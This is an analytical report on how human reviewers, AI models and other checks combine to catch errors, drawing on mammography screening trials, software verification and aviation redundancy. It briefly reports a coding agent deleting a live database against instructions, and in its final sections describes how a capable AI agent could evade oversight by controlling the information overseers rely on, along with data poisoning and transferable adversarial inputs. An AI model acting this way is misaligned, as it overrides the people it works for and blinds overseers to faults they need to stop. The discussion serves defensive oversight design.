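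### Four rules for the same errors

Suppose 1,000 items are waiting for approval and 100 of them are faulty. A person and an AI model judge every item separately. Each misses 20 of the faulty items and raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 sound ones. They share eight misses and nine false alarms. If their errors were independent, they would share about four misses and two false alarms, so their errors are correlated but mostly different.

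A majority vote needs a third voter. Suppose we add a second AI model that is equally accurate. It shares 12 misses and 21 false alarms with the first model, but only 8 misses and 9 false alarms with the person. All three share six misses and six false alarms.

| Rule | Faulty items missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Use one judge alone | 20 | 45 |
| Stop an item if either the person or the first model objects | 8 | 81 |
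| Stop it only if both object | 32 | 9 |
| Take the majority of all three | 16 | 27 |
| When the person and the first model disagree, follow whichever seems likelier to be right (correctly 75% of the time) | 14 | 27 |

Stopping on any objection leaves only the misses that both judges share, but it produces every false alarm that either judge raises (45 + 45 − 9 = 81, because nine are shared). Compared with one judge, it prevents 12 misses but adds 36 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms but adds misses. Shared misses make stopping on any objection less effective, while shared false alarms reduce its total number of false alarms. When both must object, shared false alarms weaken the rule and shared misses reduce its total number of misses.

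Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, measured this trade-off among 15,356 women in Germany. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the case went to a conference if either reader or the AI flagged it. The two readers alone would have found 105 cancers. The AI's flags led to ten more, but also added 861 cases to the conference and 149 recalls for further tests.

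A majority vote can reduce both missed cases and false alarms because it outvotes mistakes that only one member makes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports this effect for three language models that looked for posts breaking a platform's rules. Their majority vote found more of these posts than the models did individually and wrongly flagged fewer others. On a score that combines both kinds of error, the models' vote was still 0.6 to 1.8 points below a single trained human reviewer, while a vote of three reviewers was about three points above the single reviewer.

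The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for majority votes. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, adding voters brings the probability that the majority is right closer to 1. With independent errors, the three judges in the example would together miss about 10 faulty items instead of 16, and raise 7 false alarms instead of 27. Kohli found that the majority vote of the panel of nine language models, which was worth about two independent votes, was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the majority vote of nine independent voters would have been.

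Following whichever judge is more likely to be right could in principle remove the most errors. The person and the first model disagree on 96 items. Always choosing correctly between them would leave only the eight misses and nine false alarms they share, which no choice between the two can correct. But choosing by coin toss gives 20 misses and 45 false alarms on average, the same as one judge alone. The benefit depends on knowing which judge to believe, and the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested gained almost nothing.

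### What arbitration keeps and discards

British breast screening combines several of these rules. Two people read each mammogram, and a disagreement between them only sends the case to further readers, who decide whether to recall the woman. Some centres also re-examine cases that both readers want to recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an AI made by Google replaces the second reader. They used old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Of these women, 371 had a cancer that the original screening did not find and that came to light later, either between screenings or at the next one. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases again for the study. The published percentages give these results:

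| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Later cancers that at least one of them flagged | 51 | 124 |
| Later cancers still flagged after arbitration | 21 | 31 |
| Healthy women whom at least one of them flagged | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women still flagged after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The AI made different errors from the human readers. Of the cancers diagnosed later, one reader paired with the AI flagged 73 more than two human readers did, but the difference fell to ten after arbitration.

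The arbitrators had good reasons for many of these decisions. They correctly dismissed 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy cases that the AI had flagged. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the cases where the arbitrators wrongly dismissed a cancer, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast. The arbitrators could also compare the scan with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse, and may have been reassured when they saw no change. Even so, in more than half of the 84 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI when it had marked the cancer correctly.

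Warren and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader with the AI still cut total reading time by 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%. Final accuracy was about the same in both arrangements, so the AI's different errors saved work but led to hardly any earlier detection.

### When a pair can beat its better member

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derived how complementarity depends on the two members' accuracy and on the correlation between them.

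In their model, each member gives every possible answer a score, and the right answer tends to score highest. A member's strength, d, is the right answer's average lead divided by the random scatter in the scores. The correlation between the two members' scores is ρ (rho). If a method combines the scores in the best possible way, the strength of the pair follows from a formula that we can rearrange as:

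d² = dS² + (dW − ρdS)² / (1 − ρ²)

Here dS is the strength of the stronger member and dW that of the weaker. The last term is the gain from combining them, which is zero when dW = ρdS. At that point, the weaker member's scores add no information about the right answer beyond what the stronger member's scores provide.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. The formula gives these accuracies for the AI and a person together:

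| Person's accuracy alone | Pair's accuracy if ρ = 0 | Pair's accuracy if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.5% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| 70% | 91.7% | 90.0% |

With a correlation of 0.4, a person who is right 70% of the time adds nothing to this AI. Even with no correlation, the person adds less than two percentage points. When the two disagree, the AI is usually right, so the best method can side with the person only when the person is unusually confident or the AI unusually unsure. (The correlation ρ concerns the scores behind the answers, and is usually higher than φ, which concerns only whether the answers are right.)

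Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. The condition for a pair to beat its better member is similar.

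The experiment also measured how much the combining method matters. On the most distorted images, the pairs were 63.6% accurate when the method combined only their answers, and 74.8% accurate when it also used both members' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. The people, the networks and their mistakes were the same in both cases. Just asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high helped, because it provided a basis for choosing between the two members' answers when they disagreed.

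These networks are now old, but a weak partner can also reduce accuracy when language models are combined. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), combining a small model, R1-8B, with either of two stronger ones was less accurate than a vote among eight answers from the stronger model alone. Doctors and language models may be better matched. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that groups containing both diagnosed written cases most accurately.

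### When the person does the combining

In most experiments on people working with AI, the person sees the AI's output and then decides, so the same person makes one of the judgements and also combines them, without a formula. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known review, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. More than 95% of the systems it covered worked this way. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference in performance between the person with the AI and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means that the person with the AI did worse.

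| Results included | g |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but adding a person usually made the AI's results worse.

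In one experiment in the review, for example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks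 to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The evidence is too weak to say that the loss has grown, but newer models haven't removed it. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though that could reflect other differences between the studies.

In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, the best possible combination is never worse than its stronger member. The losses must therefore come from how people used the AI's answers or from how those answers changed their own judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people received both this feedback and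 the AI's explanations, the average effect was positive (g = 0.30), but this could be due to chance. With explanations but no feedback, it was clearly negative (g = −0.31). No study varied the feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues also note that gains are well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them statistically.

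None of these averages measures protection against rare, serious errors, which a reviewer may provide even while lowering average accuracy.

### The Swedish screening trial

The most extensive evidence from a working service comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

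The main outcome, the number of interval cancers, took longer to collect. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after screening has missed it and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the count in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

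| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial showed, as intended, that the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI. The rate fell slightly, but that could be due to chance.

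The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been diagnosed within the next two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive tumours. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet distinguish these from the cancers where early detection helps.

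MASAI is good evidence for this way of working, but it provides little evidence on whether radiologists and the AI err independently, because the radiologists could see the AI's risk score before they read a mammogram. Only the AI's marks on the image were hidden until they had finished. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert to high-risk cases and less inclined to recall low-risk ones. This bias should help on average if the AI is usually right, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss a cancer that the AI scored as low-risk.

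The trial also didn't record what the same radiologist would have decided without the score, so it can't show how often radiologists miss the AI's errors. An AI that was more accurate than a second radiologist could have produced the same results, even if its errors overlapped heavily with the radiologists' errors. However, the radiologists didn't just follow the AI. They had instructions to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 39% of them.

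Other screening studies have kept the human and AI judgements more separate. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read without seeing the AI's result. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many, so adding a radiologist to the AI raised detection by about 6%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which none of the regular readers, including the arbitrator, saw the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks. This design records the unaided human decision and still allows it to be corrected using the AI's result.

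### What agreement and disagreement mean

If two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. This is true however correlated their errors are, so disagreement is always a good reason to look again. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

In the example of 1,000 items, a quarter of the items on which the person and the first model disagree are faulty, compared with 1% of those both approve. An item the person approves has a 2.3% chance of being faulty. If the model also approves it, the chance falls to 1%, but it would fall to 0.5% if their errors were independent.

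The London data allow the same comparison for mammograms. Over the full follow-up, including cancers found at the original screening, 15.9 in every 1,000 women had a cancer. Among those whom two human readers had both passed, the figure was 7.7, and among those whom a reader and the AI had both passed, it was 6.3. Agreement between a person and the AI was therefore slightly better evidence than agreement between two people, but neither came close to ruling cancer out. (Some of these cancers were probably not yet visible on the scan.)

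Disagreement between the AI and human readers can be a useful warning but still take a lot of work to follow up. In the German study, the AI and at least one human reader both flagged 362 cases, and 25% of those were cancers. Of the 1,902 cases that only one side flagged, 1.2% were cancers. Ignoring these disagreements would have missed 23 of the 115 cancers found, but the conference had to discuss about 80 disagreements for each cancer.

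The number of disagreements also gives a minimum for the number of errors. The person and the model in the example disagree 96 times, so they must make at least 96 errors between them, and they actually make 130. The number of disagreements doesn't give a maximum, since two copies of the same faulty program never disagree, however many errors they make. If disagreements between a reviewer and an AI become rarer, the AI may have improved, or the reviewer may have started to follow it, in which case the errors remain without the disagreements that would have revealed them.

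## Checks that work on different principles, and deliberate attack

If a person and an AI make the same wrong assumption, they agree, and no rule for combining their verdicts can reveal the mistake. An organisation can reduce this risk by finding out what its checkers have in common and adding a check that works on a different principle.

### What two checkers can share

Ghanem writes about software projects in which AI models write the code, defend it against attack and test it for weaknesses. The usual safeguard is to have a separate organisation check the work. IEEE Std 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, defines independent checkers as technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same model, or models trained on the same public code.

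He therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of roles, which someone has to measure for each pair. A model may be a good check on one code-writing model and a poor check on another. It may also catch one kind of fault independently, such as memory errors, and share the writer's weakness on another, such as rules about who may see which data. Ghanem lists six things that two roles can share:

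| What both roles share | What can go wrong | Does a model from another company help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same idea of normal code, or learn from the same corrupted data | Usually not |
| Ancestry, such as a common base model | Both make nearly the same errors | Partly |
| Training methods, safety tuning and company | Both acquire the same habits, and the judge may favour work like its own | Mostly |
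| Tools, instructions and retrieved documents | One bad setting or document misleads both | No |
| Method of checking | Two checkers that rely on learned patterns overlook the same unusual fault | No |
| The standard they check against | Both approve work that meets the wrong standard | No |

The answer in the third row is only "mostly" because, as Ghanem notes, different companies often test their models on the same benchmarks.

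He cites a study by Norbert Tihanyi and others of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models as evidence that the company behind a model makes little difference to its errors. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. But making the same kinds of error is different from failing on the same tasks, as the 1986 experiment showed. The Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared are a clearer example, because they chose the same wrong option on almost every question both got wrong.

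A checker from a different company can still be a reasonable first choice. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from another model family improved accuracy the most. Ghanem predicts that measured overlap in data, ancestry and training will predict shared failures better than the company name does. Nobody has tested this directly, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured whether models in all three of his roles fail together.

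### Whether people share the same blind spots

One objection is that people share training too. Programmers read the same textbooks and copy the same habits, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. If shared training makes one model a poor check on another, it might make people poor checks as well.

Ghanem replies that what matters is the overlap between the person and the machine, not between one person and another. Two human reviewers could miss exactly the same errors, and either would still be a good check on an AI whose errors were different. (Adding the second of those reviewers would achieve nothing.)

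This is logically right, but the two studies he cites give it only limited support. In one, small image changes that reliably fooled models influenced people much less, and only when they had very little time to look. The other study altered malicious programs so that a learned detector would pass them. The altered programs still did harm, so an analyst who examined their behavior could in principle have detected them. This gives us reason to expect analysts to do better than the detector, but the study didn't measure how often they do. Both studies also concern deliberate attacks, whereas most of a reviewer's work is finding ordinary mistakes.

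The later measurements by Shi and colleagues are better evidence. They fit Ghanem's expectation that models' errors overlap less with people's errors than with each other's, although people's errors were still clearly correlated with the models'.

Ghanem also accepts that a person's independence is easy to lose. He cites an experiment by Neil Perry and others in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

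### Backups that use another principle

Engineers often go beyond using different people or companies and build a backup that uses different inputs or a different physical principle, which is called functional diversity. The safety system described earlier, for example, has one channel for temperature and another for pressure, so a faulty thermometer can affect only one of them.

Even so, the two channels may not fail independently, because temperature and pressure usually change together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999), in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, consider functional diversity good practice, but say it doesn't justify multiplying the two failure rates.

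A backup simple enough to be free of faults allows a stronger claim about reliability. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system that doesn't depend on software. Either can shut down the reactor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to calculate the reliability of such a pair.

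Suppose the complex system fails on a share pA of the occasions when the plant needs it, and pB is the probability that the simple system contains any design fault at all. Both can fail together only if the complex system fails and the simple one has a fault. The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever happens on a particular day. If pA and pB are known, a failure of the complex system therefore gives no further information about whether the simple one is faulty, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

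probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

If the main system's chance of failing on a given occasion (pA) is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that the backup is faulty (pB) is 1 in 100, both fail on at most 1 occasion in 100,000. This is an upper limit because it assumes that a faulty backup fails every time the main system does.

Uncertainty about the two numbers can make them dependent again. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor's hazards, which would have made both systems worse. If they did, pA is 0.0055 and pB is 0.055. If they didn't, pA is 0.0005 and pB is 0.005. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the limit rises to about 3 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby warn about this kind of link and show how assessors can allow for it.

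The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent behind a simple fixed rule, such as one that blocks any payment above a set amount. Engineers can examine such a rule far more thoroughly than they can a language model. But the rule protects only against the harm it describes, so a fraudulent payment below the limit would still go through.

### Airbus and Boeing

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes Airbus's primary and secondary flight control computers, which have different processors, functional specifications and software. The secondary computers do less, which makes them simpler and more robust. Each computer also has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which run different software. If the two channels' results differ significantly, the computer cuts itself off and another takes over.

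Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which the difference between primary and secondary computers helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both primary computers overheated because they came from a batch containing a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an odd failure of one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both cases began with hardware, so they support using different hardware but provide little evidence about using different software.

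The service record of diverse software is encouraging but hard to interpret. Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts of Airbus flight controls that use diversity. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 2001 that differently written programs had sometimes disagreed in service, but a disagreement can come from a brief hardware fault as well as a software error that the other program corrected. Airbus's certification did not rely on software diversity.

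Boeing decided against separate software teams for its 777 so that programmers could stay in close contact with system engineers. According to Pilgrim, an engineer at the supplier of the plane's flight computers, the original plan was to use three programming languages, but the final system used a subset of one language, Ada, on three different kinds of hardware. Bernd, a member of a pilots' forum, quotes Yeh's explanation of why close contact mattered, from *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998). In Boeing's experience, errors came most often from requirements that were wrong or misread. Close contact reduced misreadings and let programmers point out problems while the engineers were still writing the requirements.

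The two companies gave priority to different risks. Separate programs protect against one team's coding errors, and close contact protects against a misunderstanding that every team would otherwise repeat. An organisation that uses people to review an AI can get some of both protections by hiding the AI's answer from reviewers until they have made their own judgement, while letting them talk freely to the people who know what the work is for.

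Airbus also found that differences between designs have to be planned. As the number of component suppliers shrank, two design teams choosing parts independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. The teams now agree in advance to use different parts. Buyers of AI models face a similar problem if the products they choose from are built on the same few base models.

### Analysers, tests and proofs

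Some software checks don't depend on a language model's judgement. A static analyser examines code for known kinds of fault without running it. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. A proof checker confirms that every step of a mathematical proof about the program is valid. Ghanem prefers such checks to another model wherever they exist, because they don't rely on what a model has learned to treat as normal code.

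Suppose a hospital asks a coding agent for software that lets doctors open patient records. The hospital wants only the doctors treating a patient to see that patient's record, but it wrote "doctors may open records" in the specification.

| Check | What it can catch, whichever model wrote the code | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Kinds of fault it was built to find, such as unsafe use of memory | Access rules that are wrong only because of what the hospital intended |
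| Fuzzer | Inputs that crash the program | Records shown to the wrong doctor without a crash |
| Tests | Any result that differs from the expected one | Cases nobody tested, or tests with the wrong expected result |
| Proof checker | Any invalid step in a proof that the code meets its formal specification | A specification that lets every doctor open every record |

Tests are only as independent as the source of their expected results. Running a test shows what the program actually does, even if the model predicted something else. But if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same mistake about what the program should do, and the tests can pass despite it.

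Proofs give the strongest assurance, within stated limits. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code matches its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly.

Ghanem says that the weakness of these tools is coverage, not independence. They do work on different principles from a model, but their misses can still coincide with its errors. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 faults and an analyser can detect 60 of them. If a person runs the analyser afterwards, it catches 60. If the agent has already run the analyser and fixed everything it reported, only the other 40 faults remain, and a second run catches none. The analyser's conditional miss rate has risen from 40% to 100%, although neither the analyser nor the agent's habits have changed. The final check therefore needs to include something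 the agent could not use while it was working.

Combining tools has the same limit, because two analysers that look for the same kinds of fault will mostly miss the same faults. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) show that the value of a combination depends on how effective each technique is and how far their failures depend on each other.

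One advantage of these tools over a model reviewer is consistency. Ghanem cites a study by Saad Ullah and others in which renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about one case in six. Newer models may be more consistent, but renaming a variable throughout a program does not change a proof checker's result.

### When the specification is wrong

In the hospital example, a second coding agent, a panel of models and a proof checker could all approve the software, and all would be correct according to the written specification. In the difficulty model, the specification makes the failure certain for every program that follows it. More diverse checkers don't help if they all use that specification as the standard.

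Such faults are common. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* analysed 588 defects reported in the requirements of one automotive project at Bosch over four and a half years. In 61% of them, the requirement was incorrect or incomplete. The study covers only reported defects, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed.

In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby suggests judging critical software against the few claims that the whole system's safety depends on, because detailed specifications may be flawed. In the hospital, one such claim could be that nobody sees a record without a medical reason. A short claim like this is easier to get right than a long specification, and a reviewer who starts from it might notice that the specification allows too much access. But the claim can also be wrong, and a hospital that forgot about emergencies when writing it might lock out a doctor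 who urgently needs a record.

A part that every other part relies on can cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Rushby describe an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of the data on the angle of the wings to the airflow. The filtering software had no diverse backup, so the diversity elsewhere in the flight controls gave no protection.

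### What remains for people

Ghanem argues that even if machines do most of the checking, people must still decide what the system is for, answer for what it does, and have the authority to stop it.

Ghanem's argument about specifications is really about who has the right to decide. If the hospital's document is ambiguous, only the hospital can say which doctors should have access. But a language model that knows how hospitals usually handle records might notice the problem and ask whether the rule was meant to be so broad, and Ghanem would let a model draft a correction. He also cites as support the failures that Ron and colleagues traced to hard or ambiguous parts of the missile specification. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mistake behind most of those failures was in the geometry, where the specification was clear.

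Accountability depends on law and organisation, as Ghanem acknowledges, and a country could arrange it differently. He also argues that people take more care if they know they will have to justify a decision. That is plausible, but making someone responsible doesn't give them the time or knowledge to find an error.

The authority to stop a system is useful only if there is time to use it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. A snapshot made it possible to restore the data. The company then separated test data from live data automatically, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures don't require anyone to notice a bad command in time.

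For actions too fast for human approval, Ghanem suggests that a person set limits in advance. For example, a system might be allowed to block a suspicious user for an hour, because the block ends by itself. He would allow more autonomy for actions that are easy to undo, do little damage if wrong, can be independently verified and give an attacker little to exploit.

None of the three jobs requires a person to approve each output. Ghanem's argument therefore supports human control over an AI system's purpose and limits much more than it supports using a human in the loop to catch individual errors. Machines can do much of the work of catching errors. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities without human help, and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found.

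### When an attacker chooses the input

The measures of shared failure described so far are averages over the cases that normally arise, but an attacker looks for a case that every checker will miss.

Suppose two pairs of checkers look for dangerous files. In pair 1, both checkers always miss the one dangerous file in 1,000 that has a certain unusual feature, and each independently misses 5% of the others. In pair 2, each checker independently misses 10% of one half of the dangerous files and none of the other half.

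| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous files each checker misses | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Dangerous files both miss in ordinary use | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Chance that both miss the attacker's best choice | 100% | 1% |

Pair 1 is better on both measures in ordinary use but useless against an attacker who knows about the unusual feature. Ordinary risk depends on the average of θA(x) × θB(x), while the risk from a fully informed attacker depends on the highest value of that product. A test on a few hundred typical files would probably include none with the unusual feature.

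Even pair 2 needs a limit on repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 attempts without being stopped has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

An input designed to mislead one model often misleads others, which researchers call transfer. Ghanem cites work by Ambra Demontis and others, who found that transfer was stronger between models that responded similarly to small changes in their input. In some cases the second model got everything wrong. An attacker may therefore be able to find weaknesses in the checking model without access to it, if a similar model is available.

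Attackers can also corrupt the data that models learn from. If the models that write, review and test a program learned from the same corrupted source, all three may treat the same dangerous code as normal. This is one reason Ghanem's list starts with training data.

A check that works on a different principle makes an attack harder, because the same input has to get past both the model and the check. Small changes that fool an image model usually don't affect a person, and a proof checker has no learned behaviour to exploit. But an attacker can look for faults that an analyser wasn't built to detect. And a person who isn't fooled by the input may still approve it, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did with obviously dangerous commands.

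### The overseer as a target

Adding a person also gives attackers someone new to attack. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, analysed human oversight with a method that security specialists use to look for weaknesses in computer systems. They start from four things an effective overseer needs, and an attack on any one of them can defeat the oversight:

- enough knowledge of the AI system and of what an intervention would do, which false or missing information can undermine;
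- the power to intervene, which is lost if the controls stop working;
- control over their own actions, which threats can take away;
- the intention to do the job properly, which an overseer who has taken a bribe no longer has.

The attacker could be a criminal, a foreign government or, as Ditz and colleagues suggest, a capable AI agent trying to avoid oversight. Their study maps possible weaknesses and defences, but doesn't measure how often such attacks happen or succeed.

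It does expose a gap in one of Ghanem's arguments. He says that if an attacker has compromised the models, the only control that survives is the authority to stop the system from outside. But the overseers in Ditz and colleagues' analysis learn what the AI is doing from data the AI sends and from software that helps them interpret it. An attacker who controls that information can make everything look normal, so a person with a working stop button sees no reason to press it. Overseers need some evidence that reaches them by another route, such as the reports that users can send directly to overseers in Ditz and colleagues' design.

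## Measuring independence in use, and what the law asks

An organisation's conditional miss rate depends on its own AI, reviewers, cases and working arrangements, so the organisation can't take the rate from a published study. It can measure the rate itself if it has enough cases where the AI was wrong and a reliable way to identify them.

### A test on known cases

A basic test has five steps:

1. Draw cases at random from the AI's ordinary work, and establish the right answers from a source that neither the AI nor the reviewers influence, such as a later biopsy.
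2. Fix the AI's version and record its answer to each case.
3. Ask reviewers to judge the cases without seeing the AI's answers, and record what they decide.
4. Ask other reviewers, chosen at random, to judge the same cases in the usual way, with the AI's answer in front of them.
5. Take only the cases the AI got wrong, and calculate the share that each group missed.

The organisation can easily make mistakes when collecting the known answers. If it counts only the errors its reviewers reported, it will conclude that they never miss any. Checking only the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed has nearly the same effect, because it leaves out every case where both gave the same wrong answer.

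Suppose an AI is wrong on 400 of 20,000 cases, and reviewers working alone are wrong on 12% of all cases. If reviewers miss a share m of n AI errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The results might look like this:

| | Share of the AI's errors missed | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if failures were independent | 12% | 24 |
| Reviewers working alone | 30% (26% to 34%) | 60 |
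| Reviewers who see the AI's answer | 45% (40% to 50%) | 90 |

These reviewers miss 45% of the AI's errors in ordinary work. Independent failures would account for 12 percentage points of that. Another 18 arise because the AI's errors are harder than average for people too, and the last 15 arise because reviewers see the AI's answer. Having reviewers judge before they see that answer could eliminate at most those 15 points. The organisation would need a checker with different weaknesses to reduce the 18.

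The true margins may be wider than the formula gives. If most of the 400 errors repeat a few mistakes, or only two people did all the reviewing, the test provides less information than 400 unrelated errors would.

The organisation could save time by giving reviewers the 400 errors and only a few hundred correct cases. But errors would then be far more common than in real work, and the measured miss rate would probably be too low, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

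### Planted errors

A quicker method is to plant errors in the reviewers' ordinary workload and count how many they catch. Anthropic did this when it showed testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session. An organisation can plant hundreds of errors in the time its AI takes to make a few dozen, and see whether the catch rate falls over a shift or a year.

Ghanem suggests tracking this catch rate alongside how often reviewers overrule the AI. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who has approved 500 outputs in a row has almost certainly approved an error.

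Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention, but the AI's own errors may be harder to see. Ghanem therefore proposes a test set that mixes flaws the AI produced, flaws from another source, and matching items without flaws. The reviewer's miss rates on the two kinds of flaw give the coincident-failure ratio.

Estimating this ratio precisely takes a lot of data. If a reviewer misses 45 of 100 AI flaws and 30 of 100 planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, but the 95% range runs from just above 1 to about 2.2. Ghanem also wants a separate ratio for each kind of fault, since a reviewer may share the AI's weakness on one kind and not on another. With 20 flaws of each origin and the same percentages, the range would be 0.7 to 3.4, which is too wide to show whether the reviewer misses AI flaws more often than planted ones.

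Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. The test set should stay secret and change regularly, because an attacker who knows its contents can prepare for it.

Planted errors could also help an organisation decide whether to review every action. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to check, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each action, provided the AI can take only limited actions that are mostly easy to undo. Nobody has tested this directly, and a small audit may catch fewer errors. An audit of one action in ten can find at most about a tenth of the errors, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands by approving or rejecting them one at a time. The audit would do better only if the errors it found led to fixes that prevented others.

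All of these tests use errors that somebody has already recognised. If the AI, the reviewers and the people who wrote the answer key share a misconception, the test will count their mistake as a correct answer.

### How many cases the test needs

Rearranging the margin formula gives the number of AI errors needed for a chosen margin E:

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / E²

The number of errors needed is largest when the miss rate is 50%. At that rate, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 errors. An AI that is wrong on 2% of cases makes that many errors in about 19,000 cases, and someone has to establish the right answer for every case.

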